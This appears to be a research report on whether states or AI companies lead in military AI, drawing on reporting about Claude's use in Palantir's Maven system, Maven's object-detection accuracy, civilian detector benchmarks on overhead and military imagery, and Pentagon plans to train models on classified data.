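The US campaign in Iran is an example of such a combination. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relays press reports that the Maven Smart System, command software from the defence company Palantir, combined Claude with classified satellite and surveillance data. Anthropic had no satellites or missiles, and as far as outsiders know, the Pentagon had no comparable model of its own.

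Mass surveillance is another candidate. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) points out that the US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but powerful AI could combine them into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life". A company could presumably buy the same records, but only the state can add its secret files and the power to arrest people.

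### Who can test the combined system

If the combination view is right, a company can't find out how dangerous its model is in military hands by testing the model alone. It may also know little about how the military uses the model. Claude Gov, the Pentagon's version of Anthropic's model, gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can see neither the scores nor the prompts, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The scoring software can't block anything. Anthropic bans certain uses by contract but has no technical means of enforcing the bans. The government did not dispute these facts.

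The Pentagon and the cloud companies that host Claude test each new version before approving it for operations. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with earlier results and with human answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, and it said in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that it had never tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

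Other arrangements could give a company a better view. The Pentagon's agreements with AI companies include fine-tuning models on the department's own data, according to *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025). Engineers who do that work would presumably see some results. But the same paper calls official guidance on testing such models for reliability "long-awaited".

Outsiders see even less, since results from the Pentagon's evaluations of Claude don't appear to be public. The Pentagon's operational test office publishes a yearly summary of its work on weapons and other systems, most recently DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). However, Hegseth has halved its staff, according to a Brennan Center report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. More testing would have limits, because nobody can fully explain why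 a large model gives a particular answer. Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the appeals court hearing on Anthropic, Bloomberg Government reported.

### Making the combination view testable

The combination view can easily become true of everything. A fighter jet needs a company's engine and a state's pilots, yet people can still sensibly ask which air force has the best fighters. For the view to be informative, its supporters have to name a task that neither half could do alone.

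An agency could test the combination view by trying the same task with its older software and secret data, with the company's model alone, and with the company's model and the secret data. If only the third test succeeds, the combination view is right about that task. If the older software succeeds, the state already had the capability. If the company's model succeeds without the secret data, the company already had the capability, even if the company had no way to use it in a war.

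Nobody has published such a comparison for Maven, and its history gives some reason to doubt the view. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven's software was already helping US forces find targets in Iraq and Syria in December 2017, years before Claude existed. Claude may have made target selection much faster, or it may have contributed mainly summaries and paperwork. The Pentagon's quick switch to other suppliers also suggests that Maven didn't need Anthropic's model in particular.

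The combination view is therefore more convincing as an explanation of where danger comes from than as a claim about new abilities. A state can quickly become more dangerous by buying a better model and connecting it to existing sensors and weapons, even if none of the parts is new.

### The case that military AI is weak and over-trusted

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, make the fullest case for the over-trust view in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They compare military AI with nuclear power, where engineers have to show that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety engineers grade protective functions on a four-level scale. At the lowest level, a function may fail up to 10% of the times it is needed, and at the highest, no more than 0.01%. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that militaries are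 using general AI models that haven't met any such standard, and that companies have offered general benchmarks and vague promises about "safety" instead.

They also argue that claims about military AI are hard to verify. Other countries can detect the explosion from a nuclear test, but software offers no such proof. They add that misleading claims have often hidden the human labour behind supposed AI, making it difficult to know what states can really do. But they cite only a news story about a shopping app whose "AI" turned out to be workers in the Philippines, which is a reason to be suspicious of start-ups but weak evidence about armies. The broader point, that outsiders should not accept a state's claims about its AI without evidence, doesn't depend on this example.

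Their better evidence comes from Gaza, where the Israeli military used an algorithm that counted mobile phones near a target to estimate how many civilians an attack might harm. It didn't account for phones that were switched off or children who had none. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that errors like this build up when one system's output feeds into the next.

Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, produced with the AI Now Institute, follows this process through a fictional attack. The attack's kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result, has six stages. An analyst who doesn't speak the local dialect has to trust a machine translation, then gets three minutes to review the evidence against a man. Because the attack is fictional, it illustrates the argument but adds no evidence for it.

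More steps create more chances for error. If each of six steps is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole chain is right only about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). A human reviewer who catches 80% of the wrong results would reduce the error rate from 47% to about 9%, while one who catches only 10% would leave it at about 42%. Real errors aren't independent, and a later step can sometimes correct an earlier one, but a human check removes few errors if the reviewer approves almost everything.

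People tend to accept a computer's recommendation without checking it, especially under time pressure, which psychologists and engineers call automation bias. In one Israeli case, a language model mistranslated an Arabic word for "payment" as something like "payload", which put people on a target list. Someone caught that mistake, as Khlaaf said in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, but a busier operator might not have.

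### Why tests can mislead commanders

Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that domain shift can make a system's performance fall rapidly, a weakness known as brittleness. Lushenko teaches at the US Army War College, and most of the other researchers are at Harvard Medical School.

Varied training data doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose engineers train a targeting system on many landscapes but test it only in Europe. Each time they adjust it to raise its test scores, they fit it more closely to Europe. Its performance in the tropics can then get worse while the scores rise, even though its training data included the tropics. A system can also perform well in an exercise and fail in combat.

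Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose international standards for testing such weapons, including minimum performance in unfamiliar conditions and records of how systems fail. Each government would do its own testing, so it wouldn't have to reveal sensitive details. They also want to ban AI from nuclear launch decisions and from commanding human soldiers.

They also say that governments that don't know how well a rival's AI works may overestimate it to avoid investing too little, and may look for conflicts in which to test their own AI. An imaginary lead could therefore start an arms race, just as a real one could.

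A Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 shows how little capability is needed to kill. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes drones that flew beyond their operators' control and used AI to look for fuel canisters near a petrol station. One miscalculated its path and exploded near people running for shelter, killing three. An image recogniser of this kind needn't be more advanced than what companies have.

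### Reported gains and reported errors

Armed forces keep expanding their use of AI, which is hard to explain if it works as badly as the over-trust view holds. All the US combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations around the world, now use the Maven Smart System, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. US forces hit 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran campaign and more than 13,000 by 9 April, according to military figures in Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*.

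Khlaaf accepts that AI speeds up operations, but argued in the Democracy Now! interview that speed combined with reliability of 30 to 60% is "not really different from indiscriminate targeting". An invented example shows how the military's claims and the critics' could both be true. A targeting team picks 10 targets a day and is right 95% of the time, so it makes one mistake every two days. With AI, it picks 100 a day and is right 80% of the time. It now finds about eight times as many real targets, which its commander could fairly call a great improvement, but it also makes 40 times as many mistakes.

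The reliability figures are less solid than they sound. In PBS's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare* (2026), Khlaaf put Maven's accuracy at 30% in some situations and about 50% on average, and compared the average to flipping a coin. But a detector that searches a whole landscape and gets half its answers right does far better than chance. An accuracy of 50% could mean either that Maven misses half the vehicles, which mostly means missed opportunities for the army, or that half the things it labels as vehicles are something else, which endangers civilians. The 30% figure also comes from an investigation about two years earlier, and the software may have improved since.

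Even a correct detection can lead to a strike on people who may be civilians. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven spotted a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack on it. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected the survivor's claim of civilian harm. Shabibi also analysed the early use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. The number of strikes that Maven assisted is still secret, so outsiders cannot work out how much harm it caused.

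Better models may weaken the over-trust view. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested how well language models complied with the laws of war in simulated military decisions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92%, while Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a portable device, scored 31%. Small models often failed to identify hospitals as legally protected and approved strikes on them. So the danger may be greatest at the front, where soldiers with poor connections have to use whatever models fit on their equipment.

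*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) also found that the choice of model was the main predictor of legal and moral risk in simulated targeting. The Pentagon's change of suppliers in 2026 may therefore have altered the advice commanders get without their noticing.

Good combat records would do the most to settle the matter. If AI-assisted strikes hit what commanders intended at least as often as other strikes did, the over-trust view would be much weaker. But Khlaaf told PBS that US Central Command has admitted it doesn't know whether AI recommended some of its strikes. Khlaaf considers it trivial to make the software record this. Without such records, it is harder to learn from disasters such as the Minab school strike, and the military lacks the best evidence it could have for its own claims of success.

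### Where the four views disagree

The four views are not mutually exclusive, and someone could hold one about radar and another about hacking. The table gives the answer each view most naturally leads to on four disputed points.

| View | Does secret data give a lasting advantage? | Do some domains have no civilian counterpart? | Does access outweigh model quality? | Can a narrow lead cause loss of control? |
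|---|---|---|---|---|
| Militaries lead in some domains | Yes, if the state keeps collecting it | Yes, such as enemy radar | Often | Possibly, but misuse and escalation are likelier |
| AI companies lead here too | No, general models catch up | Few, mainly those with military sensors | No | Unlikely, since the most capable models are general |
| The danger lies in the combination | Only with a strong model to use it | Yes, but states still need companies' models | Neither is enough alone | Yes, if a capable general model gains access to networks or weapons |
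| Weak systems are over-trusted | Not if conditions change | Yes, and combat is hard to reproduce in tests | Yes, a poor model with a weapon can kill | Not through any aims of the AI, but people can give up control by approving whatever it recommends |

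## Object detection: Project Maven and civilian computer vision

Object detection is a good place to check whether secret data gives militaries a lead in AI. The Pentagon has trained detectors on its own drone and satellite imagery since 2017 through Project Maven, and civilian researchers regularly test detectors that were never trained on such imagery. The two sides rarely report the same measurements, so it helps to know how engineers build and score a detector.

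### Training and scoring a detector

Engineers usually start with a network already trained on a large public collection of photographs, mostly of everyday things such as cars, people and clocks. This first stage, called pretraining, teaches the network to pick out edges, textures and shapes that are useful for almost any picture.

Next, people label images from the task itself by drawing a box around each vehicle or person and naming it. Maven needed more than 150,000 hand-labelled images for its first training sets, and the team hoped to have a million by the end of January 2018, according to Allen (2017) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. It needed this many because drones film from different heights and angles, over crowded and empty places, and at different resolutions. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who wrote the book *Project Maven*, told The Wire China that the team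 first relied on military volunteers, but that their labels were inconsistent and some got so frustrated that they scrawled expletives on the images.

Engineers then fine-tune the network on the labelled images, adjusting its parameters until its boxes agree with the ones people drew. The boxes never match perfectly, so scoring needs a rule for how close is close enough. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU):

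IoU = area inside both boxes / area inside either box.

A detection usually counts as correct if its IoU with a labelled object is at least 0.5. Two other measures build on this:

precision = correct detections / all detections

recall = correct detections / all real objects

The detector gives each box a confidence score, and the user chooses the minimum score for a box to count. Lowering this cutoff raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision summarizes performance across all these cutoffs, so an average precision of 30% doesn't mean the detector finds 30% of the vehicles. A stricter version averages the results for IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so detectors that draw tighter boxes score higher.

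Objects are harder to detect in overhead images than in ordinary photographs. Tsourveloudis (2026) points out in *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* that detectors trained on ground-level images rely on seeing a car's wheels, which aren't visible from directly above. Objects in overhead images also crowd together and vary greatly in size.

The overlap rule is hardest to meet for small objects. Suppose a detector draws a square box of the right size, but three pixels too low and three too far right. If the vehicle is 100 pixels across, the IoU is about 0.89 and the detection counts, but if it is 10 pixels across, the IoU is about 0.32 and the same error counts as both a false detection and a missed vehicle.

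### Maven's first trials

Maven began with a demonstration by a startup. A colleague of Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who would run the project, paid the company $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone videos, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. This impressed Robert Work, then the deputy defence secretary, who approved Maven in April 2017. The demonstration came without an accuracy figure, but it showed that a small company could do a basic version of the task with unclassified footage.

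By December, Maven's algorithms were analysing live video from a small ScanEagle drone. They correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time after a few days and about 80% after just over a week, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). The team had trained them on thousands of hours of archived video from the Middle East, but the trial site had more scrub, fewer buildings and unfamiliar animals. The team updated the software six times in about eight days, so the 80% figure measures accuracy at one site after the software had been adjusted to it.

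Manson's later account of Maven is much less flattering than Allen's, which reported "strong praise" from users at the time. Kraus reports that special operations troops in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson told Hendrix (2026) that the algorithms examined each frame of video separately, so their bounding boxes flickered on and off. A Maven contractor eventually persuaded the operators to try again. During one live raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. But more than half of Maven's detections were wrong.

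The 80% and the "more than half wrong" could both be accurate. Suppose a video contains 100 people and vehicles, and the software labels 80 of them correctly but also draws 100 boxes around rocks and shadows. An official could say that it identifies 80% of the objects (its recall), while an operator would see that 100 of its 180 boxes are wrong (low precision). Government Executive doesn't say how the Pentagon counted, and it places the trial in the Middle East, so the two accounts may also describe different deployments.

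The Economist's *The AI that transformed American warfare* (2026), another review of the book, reports that the early algorithms labelled clouds in Somalia as flying school buses and, a year later, trees in Afghanistan as people. But the algorithms were also fast. On video from one planned drone strike, an analyst had taken 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team later ran Maven on the same footage, it found the shepherd in less than a second.

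### Comparisons with human analysts

The Maven team struggled to compare its algorithms with people because nobody had measured how well people did the job. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps later produced some comparisons. In October 2021 its targeting lead, Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, described a test in which AI alone had 44% precision and human analysts about 85%. When the AI showed analysts where to look, precision exceeded 95%. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In DOD Experiments, Target Identification Gets Faster, More Accurate With AI* reports that the work took about an hour instead of more than five.

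*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of a 2024 Bloomberg article, reports tests in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for analysts working with the corps. The rise from 44% to 60% over three years may not reflect progress, because the 44% figure is precision, the 60% figure could be recall, and the two tests may have used different images.

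Both comparisons are between AI and people, so they provide little evidence of whether the state has a lead over companies. To show a lead, the corps would have had to run a civilian detector on the same images.

### What happens when the landscape changes

The clearest evidence about training data is a severe case of domain shift. The Economist reports that models' success rates fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people stood out against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. "Success rate" is vague, but the two figures presumably measure the same thing, which makes this comparison more useful than most of the others.

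Detection scores fell sharply again in Ukraine, to between 10% and 30%. Manson told The Wire China that the algorithms couldn't recognise objects in snow, or tell an intact tank from one whose turret had blown off. The US military then collected satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and had its suppliers retrain the algorithms, and the scores began to recover.

This supports the view that data matters a great deal, but not that old archives do. When Maven began, the military had several years of drone footage stored in cupboards that the team couldn't use with the systems of the time. Later, after years of training on other wars, the team narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. The fix came from fresh images of the enemy's vehicles there. The state's advantage was its ability to point satellites at the right road and pay people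 to label the results quickly.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed that bad weather was making an algorithm worse and worked with its developers to improve it. ExecutiveGov reports that a US Army division spent a week teaching its target-recognition software to find old vehicles on a firing range. The division's commander said the software worked well on single targets. A private company with a drone and a few scrapped tanks could train software in a similar way.

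### False detections over large areas

The Economist reported that Maven still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine. At that rate, a search of 1,000 km² would produce 10,000 false detections, and an analyst who spent five seconds on each would need almost 14 hours to dismiss them all. If the area contained 200 military vehicles and Maven found 160 of them, fewer than 2% of its detections would be real.

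The rate of ten false detections per km² doesn't measure how many vehicles Maven missed, and combining it with the other figures gives implausible results. O'Callaghan said that AI saved an analyst from searching 700 km² of imagery. If the 2021 test covered an area of that size, the AI would have made 7,000 false detections. Precision of 44% would then require about 5,500 correct detections, which is a lot of targets for an exercise. The terrain, the algorithm or the confidence setting must have been very different.

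Maven's published figures can't be ranked against one another. Some measure precision, others false alarms per area or loosely defined "success", and the imagery ranges from live drone video to satellite images. None is an average precision score, the metric most civilian researchers report.

### Civilian detectors on overhead images

Civilian researchers also have access to overhead imagery. In 2018 the Pentagon's innovation unit and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) released xView, a large public set of labelled satellite images that researchers still use. Tsourveloudis tested five open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever the user names in words, on a benchmark built from xView and three other public datasets. The benchmark has 3,592 images with 86,558 labelled objects in 80 categories. All five detectors had learned mainly from ground-level photographs, and Tsourveloudis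 gave them no further training.

The best detector, OWLv2, found 21,408 of the objects, or about 25%, and made 47,058 false detections. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 27.6%. Another detector, Grounding DINO, found 218 objects when it had to choose among all 80 category names. When Tsourveloudis told it which categories each image contained, it found up to 3,409. Tsourveloudis concludes that confusion between categories is the main problem. But Grounding DINO still missed 96% of the objects even then, so the unfamiliar view from above must also matter a great deal.

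Meta's SAM 3, a newer general detector, did only slightly better than OWLv2 on overhead images. *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (2026) tested it on DIOR, one of the four public datasets, without any training on overhead images. Its average precision was higher than OWLv2's by less than one percentage point at the usual overlap threshold and by 2.27 points on the stricter measure.

These tests used detectors that weren't trained on overhead images, but civilians can do that training too. In *Generalized Small Object Detection* (2026), a detector not trained on DIOR scored about 54% on it, and fine-tuning on DIOR's training images raised the score to 84.9%. The gain of roughly 30 points is good evidence that in-domain training helps, but it came from public images.

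*Earth-OneVision* (2026) found a similar gap in a related task, locating the object that matches a written description. A model with 2 billion parameters and specialised training on overhead images got 94% right on a test built from DIOR images. Qwen2.5-VL, a general model with 3 billion parameters, got 36%, and another general model with 9 billion got 60%. All of these are much smaller than frontier models, so the result is only weak evidence of how well Gemini 4 or GPT-6 Astra would do.

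Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the predecessor of Gemini 4, provides better evidence. *DetPO* (2026) tested it on 20 varied image collections, with only a few labelled examples to learn from. With automatically optimised prompts, it reached an average precision of 26.4%, while specialist detectors given a few visual examples reached at most 14.0%. The collections weren't limited to overhead images, and a score of 26% is still poor. But general models seem to be good at learning from a handful of examples, which could matter a lot for a military that has only ten pictures of a new missile launcher.

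A general model can also pass detection work to a specialised tool. *RemoteAgent* (2026) describes a language model that does this after interpreting a vague request. The system came within one point of the best specialised detector on DIOR. With this design, the advantage depends mainly on who has the best tool for the model to call. A state could connect a company's model to its own secret detector, as the combination view would predict.

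Companies also have ample overhead imagery. Google trained the detectors in *Earth AI* (2025) on specialised aerial and satellite images, and they can be used to search for kinds of object that were not in their training data. Comparing secret military detectors with models trained only on street-level photographs would exaggerate the state's advantage.

### The STORE study

Civilian datasets mostly lack images of battle tanks under trees. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested public detectors on such targets, using images from STORE, a European Defence Fund project to build a shared database of military imagery. The researchers work at defence companies and institutes in the Netherlands, Norway, Germany, Italy, Estonia and Austria.

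The test set had 3,316 frames from 80 videos, with 5,414 people and 5,269 vehicles labelled. The vehicles included T-72 tanks, armoured personnel carriers and self-propelled howitzers, as well as ordinary cars and vans. Drones filmed 13 of the videos at a military site in France, and cameras on the ground filmed the other 67 near Kongsberg in Norway. The images have never been public, so no public detector could have been trained on them.

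Liezenga and colleagues tested six versions of YOLO, a popular family of fast detectors, and two detectors based on DETR, a newer design. They ran each one as downloaded and again after fine-tuning it on VisDrone, a public set of drone images of Chinese cities and suburbs. The detectors only had to tell people from vehicles, which is much easier than telling one tank from another. The table gives average precision at the usual overlap threshold for five of the detectors.

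| Detector | Air, as downloaded | Air, after VisDrone | Ground, as downloaded | Ground, after VisDrone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR, large | 18.7% | 25.8% | 29.7% | 21.9% |
| RT-DETR, medium | 17.5% | 27.1% | 26.9% | 18.9% |
| D-FINE | 16.9% | 23.4% | 26.2% | 19.9% |
| YOLO-World | 15.8% | 19.2% | 28.3% | 14.6% |
| YOLO11 | 13.3% | 18.8% | 26.7% | 10.6% |

The large RT-DETR, used as downloaded, had the best overall score across both views, at 29.3%. It scored 15.9% on the stricter measure. Small objects seen from the air were the hardest to detect, and no detector reached 10% on them by the stricter measure.

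The results may understate how useful the detectors would be. Some failed the overlap rule because the labelled box included a tank's gun barrel and theirs didn't, although a soldier would care only that they had found the tank. The researchers also left out the larger versions of D-FINE because training them took too much computing power. All the aerial videos came from France and all the ground videos from Norway, so the effects of viewpoint and landscape can't be separated.

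Liezenga and colleagues conclude that in-domain training is still crucial for military detectors. That is plausible, but they didn't train a model on the STORE images to test it. They found that public detectors do badly without military data, but didn't measure how much better they would do with it. They also didn't test large models that handle both text and images, which they suggest for future work.

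Training on VisDrone's images of Chinese traffic raised the medium RT-DETR's score on aerial videos of a French military site by almost 10 points. This slightly favours the civilians, because part of what a military detector needs is training on images taken from above, which are publicly available.

### Who has the imagery, and who may use it

Fine detail is the hardest part to get from public images. Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at NGA, explains in *Sensing the Threat* that an analyst may only need to know that an object is a tank, while someone choosing targets may need to know whether it is a T-72 or a newer T-90. Labels that precise are scarce, and they go out of date as an enemy modifies its equipment or changes its camouflage. Pierson adds that images of non-targets matter as much as images of targets. On this account, the state has data that companies would struggle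 to copy.

The state has difficulty using its imagery. Secrecy rules split it among agencies and classification levels, and often keep developers from seeing the data they need to retrain a model. Pierson also complains that the approval process freezes models at a particular version, so they can't keep up with the enemy. As a result, there has been a long series of pilot projects, but most analysts still search images by hand. A company with worse data but quick access to all of it could build a better detector than the state.

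Pierson thinks the technology is mature and blames institutions for the delay, but this is hard to square with Maven's record. Pierson describes models that outperform people at detection, whereas in the 18th Airborne Corps's tests people were much more accurate than the AI, though slower. Analysts who insist on checking the AI's detections may have good reasons. Pierson also says that foundation models have already reduced the need for large, specially labelled datasets. If so, secret labelled data is losing some of its value, which strengthens the case for companies being first.

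Recognising Chinese warships is probably the best candidate for a real state lead. In 2023 the Maven team began a large effort to collect images of them, and it later showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. A defence official quoted in The Economist said the United States watches China's armed forces "all the time" to get training data. Manson told Hendrix that this collection of data is still the strongest of its kind. The makers of the military's drone boats preferred their own software, even though, as Manson understands it, they had trained it on much less data.

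But there are no published scores for either side's ship detectors, so outsiders can't tell whether the drone makers were wrong. Manson also reports that accuracy is still lower than anyone would want. On a boat with a single camera, a drop of spray on the lens can make the detector lose the target.

Even if Maven's detector is better, the state wouldn't hold the lead alone, because companies built the algorithms. At least 21 companies worked on the software and AI behind the Maven Smart System, according to Probasco. Maven kept using Google's algorithms after Google left in 2019, and a startup called Xnor.ai maintained them. Apple bought Xnor.ai in 2020 and ended the work, so the Pentagon still had the drone video but no longer had the people who maintained the model.

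### A comparison that would settle the matter

An agency with secret imagery, such as NGA, could find out whether it has a lead by testing four systems on the same classified images:

- a good public detector, as downloaded
- the same detector, fine-tuned on public and commercial overhead imagery
- the same detector, fine-tuned on that imagery and on classified labels
- the newest frontier model, with a few labelled examples and access to public detection tools

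The gap between the second and third systems would show how much the secret data adds, which is *D* in the earlier formula. The gap between the third and fourth would show whether the state is ahead of what a company could offer. Analysts should take the same test, with a time limit, to provide a human baseline.

The test would need more careful scoring than Maven has had. One sensible measure is the share of real targets each system finds while making no more than, say, one false detection per km². The test should also include at least one place missing from all the training data, since a lead only on images of Afghanistan is little use in the Philippines. It would have to score broad categories such as "vehicle" separately from exact types such as T-90, because general models could match the state's systems on broad categories long before they do on exact types.

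The STORE partners could run a small version without an intelligence agency. They have the images and the detectors, and they already plan to try in-domain training. They would need to collect aerial and ground views at each of two sites, then train on videos from one site and test on the other. If a few thousand military images raised the best score from under 30% to 80%, while a frontier model stayed near 30%, the case for a state advantage would be much stronger. The result would also show that a company or a rival state could acquire the same advantage fairly easily.

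## Training general models on classified data

A detector has to train on secret images to benefit from them, but a language model can read a secret document when someone asks a question and retain nothing afterwards. As far as outsiders know, the Pentagon's language models used classified material only in this way until 2026. The Pentagon now also wants companies to train models on classified material, which would directly test whether secret data can put a state ahead.

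### Reading secrets and learning them

Retrieval-augmented generation keeps an agency's documents in a library outside the model. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) gives the example of an Iraq analyst who asks for the latest count of US warships in the Persian Gulf. A search retrieves relevant reports from the library, and a commercial model on a secure server uses them to answer. The model's weights (its parameters) don't change. The library holds only what this analyst may see, so a search for information about spies in China finds nothing.

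Training a model on classified reports stores some of their contents in its weights, where nobody can cleanly separate one report from another, so the model can't reliably share some of what it learned with an analyst working on Iraq and withhold the rest. Models memorise only some of their training text, so German's claim that the right prompt could draw out any file used in training is too strong, but an agency can't be sure in advance which parts a model will memorise. The agency could train a separate version for each group of cleared staff, though no version would learn from everything.

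Training is also a poor way to teach facts. In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023), Ovadia, Brief and colleagues gave small models multiple-choice questions about events that happened after their original training. One model got 48% right unaided and 50% after further training on articles about the events. Training on many paraphrases of the articles raised the score to 59%, but letting the original model look up the articles raised it to about 88%.

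Training is better for skills, such as understanding a dialect, and sometimes for patterns spread over many documents. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and several known ones. The model could then identify the city as Paris, although its name appeared in none of the training examples. An agency might hope to locate a hidden base in the same way, from thousands of reports that no search would bring together. But the method was unreliable, especially with smaller models and more complicated patterns.

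### The Pentagon's plan

MIT Technology Review, citing an unnamed US defence official, reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments where AI companies would train military versions of their models on classified data. beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* reprints the article's opening. A copy of the model would go into a data centre that the government had approved for classified work. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company employees with security clearances might see it in rare cases.

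The Pentagon planned to try the models on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images, before using anything classified, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. That trial could show whether the training process works, but it would provide little evidence of the value of secret reports, because a gain on satellite images doesn't imply a gain on intercepted conversations.

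The plan would keep the secrets from the public because the trained versions would stay inside the military. The greater risk is that staff would learn things above their clearance from a model shared across the department. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* relays this warning from Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI.

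### How far it has gone

As of December 2026, there is no public evidence that anyone has trained a frontier model on classified US data. In May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, but these were for running AI on classified networks, DW reported. OpenAI's earlier agreement didn't cover intelligence agencies such as the NSA, which would need a new agreement, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Those agencies hold much of the data that companies would find hardest to replace.

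Outsiders can't rule out a secret training programme. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit about the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Later versions of the contracts add new work, but the government blacked out the descriptions of it.

The readable parts of the contracts let the Pentagon give companies test datasets for military tasks and briefings on missions and threats. The stated hope is for "iterative refinement" of frontier models in areas such as intelligence analysis and cybersecurity. Sharing this material could weaken a state's lead, because a company that learns where its model fails can find public examples of the same problem, or invent some, and use them to improve the models it sells to everyone. The contracts don't show whether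 any company has done this.

The military versions of ChatGPT and Grok were almost certainly not trained on classified data, although the companies haven't published what they did use. The Pentagon added both to its GenAI.mil platform on 31 August 2026. They can handle sensitive information but nothing classified (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). A model trained on secrets could reveal them, so the government would presumably have to classify the model too, and could hardly then offer it on an unclassified platform open to three million people.

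The Pentagon describes ChatGPT Mil as "tailored to warfighter needs", but most of the tailoring seems to be in the software around the model. The platform's 1.7 million users can upload files, organise projects and build assistants for repetitive jobs such as filling out travel forms. OpenAI doesn't train its models on what they enter, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT*.

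### What happened to specialised civilian models

Bloomberg, the financial data company, is perhaps the closest civilian parallel to an intelligence agency, because it had been collecting documents for forty years when it trained its own language model. In *BloombergGPT* (2023), Wu, Irsoy and colleagues trained the model from scratch on about 363 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of financial text and almost as much general text. The model did better on financial tasks than open models of similar size.

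GPT-4, a general model released the same month, outperformed BloombergGPT on most of the tasks that Li, Chan and colleagues compared in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023). On questions that required calculations from financial reports, GPT-4 got 76% right and BloombergGPT 43%. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out the names of people, places and organisations in financial agreements, scoring 61% to GPT-4's 57%. But a much simpler and older kind of program than a large language model, trained specifically for this task on labelled examples from similar documents, scored 83%.

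In medicine, too, a general model has outperformed a specialised one. Google's Med-PaLM 2, a model adapted for medicine, scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of US medical licensing exams. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), Nori, Lee and colleagues got 90.2% from GPT-4 without any extra medical training. They did this partly by finding similar practice questions and putting them in the prompt with worked answers, so GPT-4 still benefited from extra medical data.

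These comparisons mix the effect of specialised training with the quality of the underlying model. Jeong, Garg and colleagues separated the two in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) by comparing medical models with the general models they were built from. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical language models did significantly better in 12% of comparisons, significantly worse in 38%, and tied in the rest. So specialised training can fail to improve a general model that already knows the subject, or even make it worse.

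More recent results are more favourable to specialised training. Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes a 27-billion-parameter model whose medical training raised its MedQA score from about 75% to 88%, still slightly behind DeepSeek-R1, a much larger general model. Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025), at Cisco, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on cybersecurity text, and it matched a general model almost nine times its size on some security tests. Both results, like those of EdgeRunner's military model, show that specialised training can make a small model perform like a larger one. This is valuable when a model has to run on a laptop at the front, but it doesn't put a state ahead of the companies with the largest models.

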